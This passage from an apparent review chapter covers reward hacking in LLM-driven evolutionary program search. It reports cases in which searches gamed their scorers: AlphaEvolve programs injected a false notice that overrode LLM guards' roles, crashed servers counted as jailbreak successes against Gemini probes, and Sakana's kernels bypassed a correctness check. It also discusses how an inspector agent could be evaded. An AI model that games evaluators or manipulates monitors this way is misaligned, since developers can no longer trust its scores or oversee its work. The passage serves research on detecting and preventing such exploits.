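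The number of runs can also change which method looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five programming and mathematics tasks, with 200 rounds per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud sites, EvoX was the worst of the three with one run and the best with 40. Rankings based on a single run per method, which are common in this field, are therefore unreliable. The best way to divide a budget among runs also depended on the method. With a tenth of the full budget on a scheduling task, EvoX did best with four long runs, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 short ones. The extra runs also turned up a program that exploited a gap in one task's evaluator.

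*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, compares evolution with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. An evolutionary prompt also contains earlier programs, so each new candidate takes about six times as many tokens. Comparing equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times the token budget.

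With equal tokens and the exploits removed, evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It was 23–28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem, where a good program could be improved many times over. Changing the budget mattered less than removing exploits. With the exploits already gone, switching from equal candidates to equal tokens reduced the average advantage only from 9% to 7%, whereas removing an exploit cut one method's advantage on a scheduling task from a factor of five to 2%. The margins are lower bounds, because sampling had almost stopped improving at the largest budget compared, while evolution had not.

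Evolution helped AIRA2 more. With the same eight GPUs and 72 hours, it beat independent attempts by almost 11 percentile points, and the independent attempts had nearly stopped improving after the first day. This comparison matches GPU time instead of tokens, which makes sense when each candidate has to train a model. Training a competitive model also tends to take a long series of improvements, as the geometry problem did. Such tasks give evolution more to build on, if it can tell from the scores which programs are worth building on.

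## Case reports of search exploiting its scorer

Since 2025, developers have reported several exploits besides the one that inflated one method's lead on a scheduling task. Most involve AlphaEvolve or systems modelled on it.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means obtaining a high score by a route that does not accomplish the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It applies to policies, which are rules for how an agent acts in each state. A fixed plan is a simple policy. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its average under another. The two functions are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

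J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the score and J₂ is task success, the scorer is hackable when some change from π to π′ raises the score and lowers success. In the kettle task, moving from plan A to plan B raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9 but turns a success into a failure. One wrong plan ranked above one correct plan is enough, so a scorer with 99% pairwise accuracy can still be hackable. The definition does not address whether a search will find such a pair.

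Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot can't partly clean a room. Switching to a plan with a higher score gains at least one point and loses at most one, for the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

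The score is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, for an average of 0.5 on both the score and the owner's measure. Another policy always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0 on the score and 1 for the owner. The score ranks the first policy higher, even though it is worse for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are available, a score is unhackable only if it orders them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant. For any finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs of score and true reward exist. A scorer that is safe on one list of candidate plans can therefore be hackable on another.

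*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive. It proposes a definition for scores that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before optimization. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition for hacking as

J(π*) < J(π_ref),

where J is the true reward, π* is the policy with the highest score and π_ref is the reference policy.

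For best-of-N, a natural reference is a single plan from the generator. In the earlier example where 5% of plans ordered the white kettle, overoptimization begins after six plans, but the search does worse than the reference only with 24 or more. So under the looser definition, a search can be past its best setting without having hacked its scorer.

### Three routes to a false score

A search can reach a false score in different ways:

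- The search comes across a flaw by chance. The generator proposes ordinary variations, one of them benefits from a gap in the scorer, and selection keeps it. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit that researchers evolved in 2002. It picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers instead of producing its own. That search used no language model, so nothing in it could have planned the trick.
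- The generator writes a plan aimed at the scorer. A language model can often see a description of the score, or earlier programs with their results, and can write code whose purpose is to satisfy the check.
- The agent alters or inspects the scoring process, for example by editing a test or reading the answers. Altering it is called reward tampering, which Skalse and colleagues treat as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour.

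Tampering with an evaluation function and exploiting its handling of unusual inputs need different defences. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematics, reports that some programs raised their scores by returning a data type the function was not written to handle.

It is often hard to tell whether a model exploited the scorer deliberately or by chance, because both can produce the same program. The best evidence is usually what the model wrote while generating the program.

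In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) consider the risk of exploits particularly acute when agents are powerful enough to inspect and modify the evaluation infrastructure.

### How selection spreads a flaw

A search can amplify a rare accident without any intent to cheat. As with the faulty timer described earlier, if a flaw in the scorer benefits one program in 1,000, a search of 1,000 programs will probably find one that benefits. An evolutionary search then uses that program as a parent, so programs that benefit from the flaw stop being rare.

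A flawed program with a false high score can spread its flaw quickly in OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. Its settings divide programs among five islands, which evolve separately and hold up to five programs each. In 70% of cases, OpenEvolve picks a parent from the top fifth of an island by score. On a full island, that is a single program, so a flawed program that ranks first becomes the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs. The generator sees the parent's code and usually changes only part of it, so many of the offspring inherit the flaw.

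After every 50 programs, OpenEvolve also copies the best ones to neighbouring islands. The islands form a ring, so two rounds of copying in both directions can carry a flaw to all five. Best-of-N candidates do not inherit from one another, so a false score can determine which plan is selected but does not make the other candidates worse.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes three mathematical projects with AlphaEvolve and warns that program search tends to stall or exploit loopholes if the score does not change smoothly. One likely reason is that a coarse score gives legitimate programs no credit for partial progress. If they all score 0, a program that gains one point through a loophole ranks highest.

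### Flawed evaluators in mathematics

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the problem setup. One such flaw was checking a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator that checks whether a function is positive at 100 points can accept a function that is negative between them.

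Their work on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem shows how to avoid this. The task is to find the largest shape that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They divided each movement into very small steps and counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This slightly understates the volume but prevents a shape from scoring by passing through a wall. The best shape has a guaranteed volume of 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84, compared with roughly 1.77 for the best earlier proposal.

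In another experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to play a guessing game in which they had to identify hidden mathematical functions. The evaluator included an "oracle", a language model that knew the function and answered simple questions about it. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct answer, and spent 1 unit to see the function's value at a point and 10 to ask the oracle a question. Scoring one program took hundreds of oracle calls, so the researchers used a very cheap model as the oracle.

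The early programs asked the oracle reasonable questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs worded their questions in ways that sometimes led the oracle to state the function, despite its instructions. From then on, the search mainly produced programs that obtained this leak faster. The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". The evolved programs still beat versions that could not call a language model, but the oracle often gave wrong answers, and the programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

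A second experiment, which used a logic puzzle, recorded the change from solving the problem to manipulating the scorer. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards.

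AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow the rules. The strategy is to ask a guard what they would say if asked about the prize, which makes liars and truth-tellers give the same answer. But the models playing the guards often answered this nested question wrongly, so the strategy scored only $83.

| Approach | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Correct strategy, first wording | $83 |
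| Correct strategy, clearer wording | $93–94 |
| Attempts to make the guards drop their roles | $96–103 |
| A false notice that their rules were suspended | $110 |

The last strategy fits the formal definition of a hack. It used a direct question about Door B, which works only if the guard abandons its role. If the guards kept to the rules and ignored the false notice, two of the three would answer untruthfully, and opening Door B after a "yes" would win $62 on average, less than the $70 from opening a door at random. Replacing the correct strategy with the manipulative one therefore raised the score from $83 to $110 but lowered the solution's value on the original puzzle.

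In this case there is also written evidence that the manipulation was intended. A generated comment proposed prompt injection (inserting text that overrides another model's instructions) and added that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Manipulation could raise the score only because the guards were flawed. With more reliable guards, the correct strategy would already have scored $110, and manipulation could not have improved on that.

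Some results fall short without any deception. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a program that worked on square grids of every size, but tested it only on sizes that were perfect squares. The evolved program was optimal on those sizes and inconsistent on others. This was enough for the original problem, whose grid size of 2025 is 45², but not for the general request. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which also describes using AlphaEvolve, argues more broadly that the meaning of an evolved function is inseparable from the tests, inputs, penalties and stopping rules behind its score.

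### Two searches for Gemini's safeguards

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also used it to improve the attacks that test such defences, and only this second search produced a reward hack.

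AlphaEvolve rewrote the instructions for a model that disguises harmful requests, and the score measured how often the disguised requests succeeded. In early runs, the evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so the search sometimes favoured requests that crashed the server. A search can exploit this flaw without intent, because some requests will overload a server by accident and selection will keep them.

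The researchers reduced the problem by changing the metric to count a missing response as a failure. Under the paper's final definition, a request succeeds only if it gets past the monitor and a language model judges the response at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. By this stricter measure, the optimised instructions raised the success rate from 20% to 26%, a smaller but more meaningful gain.

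The search for probes had a different problem. A design's performance can vary with the random numbers that initialise its training, which makes the search score noisy. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs, starting from an existing type, the attention probe. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in the search score came from selecting lucky initialisations. The final designs improved less on test data than the search score had suggested.

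This is an example of the optimizer's curse, since probes could get inflated scores without exploiting a loophole. The researchers reduced the noise by training each design several times with different initialisations. To help decide whether more repetitions would be worth the computation, they also simulated a simplified search in which every program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error.

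The evolved probe still had a lower weighted test error than the attention probe in the final comparison (2.53% against 3.53%). This comparison is not entirely clean, because the search had used some long-context data that the researchers otherwise kept for testing. However, the evolved design also performed well with another model on other datasets, which suggests that the overlap did not explain its success.

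Late in the search, the programs contained odd comments about things like "Holographic Attention". The researchers trace these to a prompt that asked for crazy ideas, so strange code alone is not a sign of reward hacking. They recommend starting with a short run and comparing its score with measures that the search doesn't optimise. If those measures lag behind the score, the developer should find out why before starting a longer run. This check can reveal noise and exploits, but only if the extra measures don't share the scorer's flaw.

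*ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system, tells developers to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand and to cover unusual cases. A formally unhackable evaluator is almost impossible to design when the search can produce any program. In practice, the advice means closing the loopholes that someone has thought of or that an earlier run has revealed.

### Sakana's CUDA kernels

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced *The AI CUDA Engineer*, which used evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, low-level programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The system scored each kernel by its speed, provided that its output matched that of a reference program. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

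Outside users tested the published kernels and found that some of the claims were wrong. Sakana then reported that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company strengthened its evaluation and said it would revise the paper and its results. Unlike in the AlphaEvolve cases, the flaw had already affected published claims, and outsiders could find it because Sakana had released the kernels.

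### A second agent as inspector

A developer can also have another model inspect each program before it becomes a parent, as Ishibashi and colleagues do in a system called Vesper. After a coding agent improves a program and the evaluator scores it, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper removes flagged programs from the pool of parents.

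The test task was to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve's result was 2.6358. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each version of Vesper twice, with 40 million tokens per run. In some versions, the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. The inspector was always GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, the weaker of the two models that wrote programs.

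| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs per run, with inspection | Flagged | Best valid score, with inspection | Best valid score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

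Without inspection, the stronger model's programs reached reported scores of more than ten billion. Such a score is impossible. The circles' total area, π times the sum of their squared radii, cannot exceed 1, and it follows that the sum of 26 radii is at most

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

The researchers therefore discarded every score above 3 from the versions without inspection before reporting the best result. After this correction, the best valid score was at least as high without inspection as with it in all four comparisons. These figures do not show a benefit from inspection, although the paper says it helped the stronger model. Inspection also used part of the token budget, which left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer programs.

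The results also complicate the argument about inheritance, in which Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one hack with an inflated score can make the rest of an evolutionary search meaningless. The uninspected searches with the stronger model still found excellent packings, even though some of their reported scores were absurd. Either some lines of programs without hacks must have survived, or the search found the good packings before the hacks became dominant. There were only two runs per version, so inspection might still help on other runs or tasks.

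**The inspector's errors.** The table gives the rate at which the inspector flagged programs, which may differ from the rate of actual hacks. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many flagged programs were honest or how many hacks the inspector missed. No inspected run ended with an impossible score as its best result, so the inspector evidently caught the most blatant hacks. The weaker model produced no impossible best score even without inspection, which fits its flag rate of zero. These results don't rule out subtler exploits, since a false score of 2.7 would beat every known packing and still pass the cutoff at 3. Separate software could recheck the positions of the circles in this task, but many tasks have no such exact check.

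The paper concludes that more capable models hack more often. The difference between the two models is large, but the comparison covers only one task and no other models. The agents also had full access to the files in their workspace, which included the evaluation code from the start. The flag rates could be quite different in a system where agents can't access the evaluator.

An inspector that decides which programs become parents is part of the scorer, so selection favours any exploit it misses. Suppose a run produces 92 hacks, the average number of flags in the first row of the table, and the inspector has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. About nine would get through. To have an even chance of stopping all 92, the inspector would need a more than 99% chance of catching each one.

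Ishibashi and colleagues did not test whether Vesper's search learned to get past its inspector. This could happen, since in the logic puzzle the search found wording that manipulated the language models inside the evaluator. Code comments could influence the inspector in a similar way, just as notes to the judge reversed many verdicts in Subramanian's tests. Removing comments before inspection would prevent this, but code that merely looks legitimate could still pass.

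### How often search exploits its scorer

Case reports show that these exploits occur in real searches, but not how often. Developers can only report the exploits they notice, and a score of ten billion or a crashed server is easier to notice than a program that gains 1% from a flaw. They are also less likely to report searches that found no exploit. Georgiev and colleagues describe cheating in their experiments but do not report how many of the 67 problems it affected.

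Vesper's figures come closest to a measured rate among these 2026 accounts because they include the number of programs inspected. But programs in one evolutionary run share ancestors, so the 92 flags could be a few original exploits and many copies. The rate per program therefore depends partly on how often the search reuses a flawed parent, and would not apply to best-of-N, where candidates are independent.

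The cases also do not show whether search causes more reward hacking than training does. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which training against deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. That figure cannot be compared with Vesper's, which counts programs rather than experimental settings and comes from different tasks and scorers. The two causes can also overlap. If earlier training has made a language model more likely to write code tailored to the test, a search using that model will have more exploits to select from.
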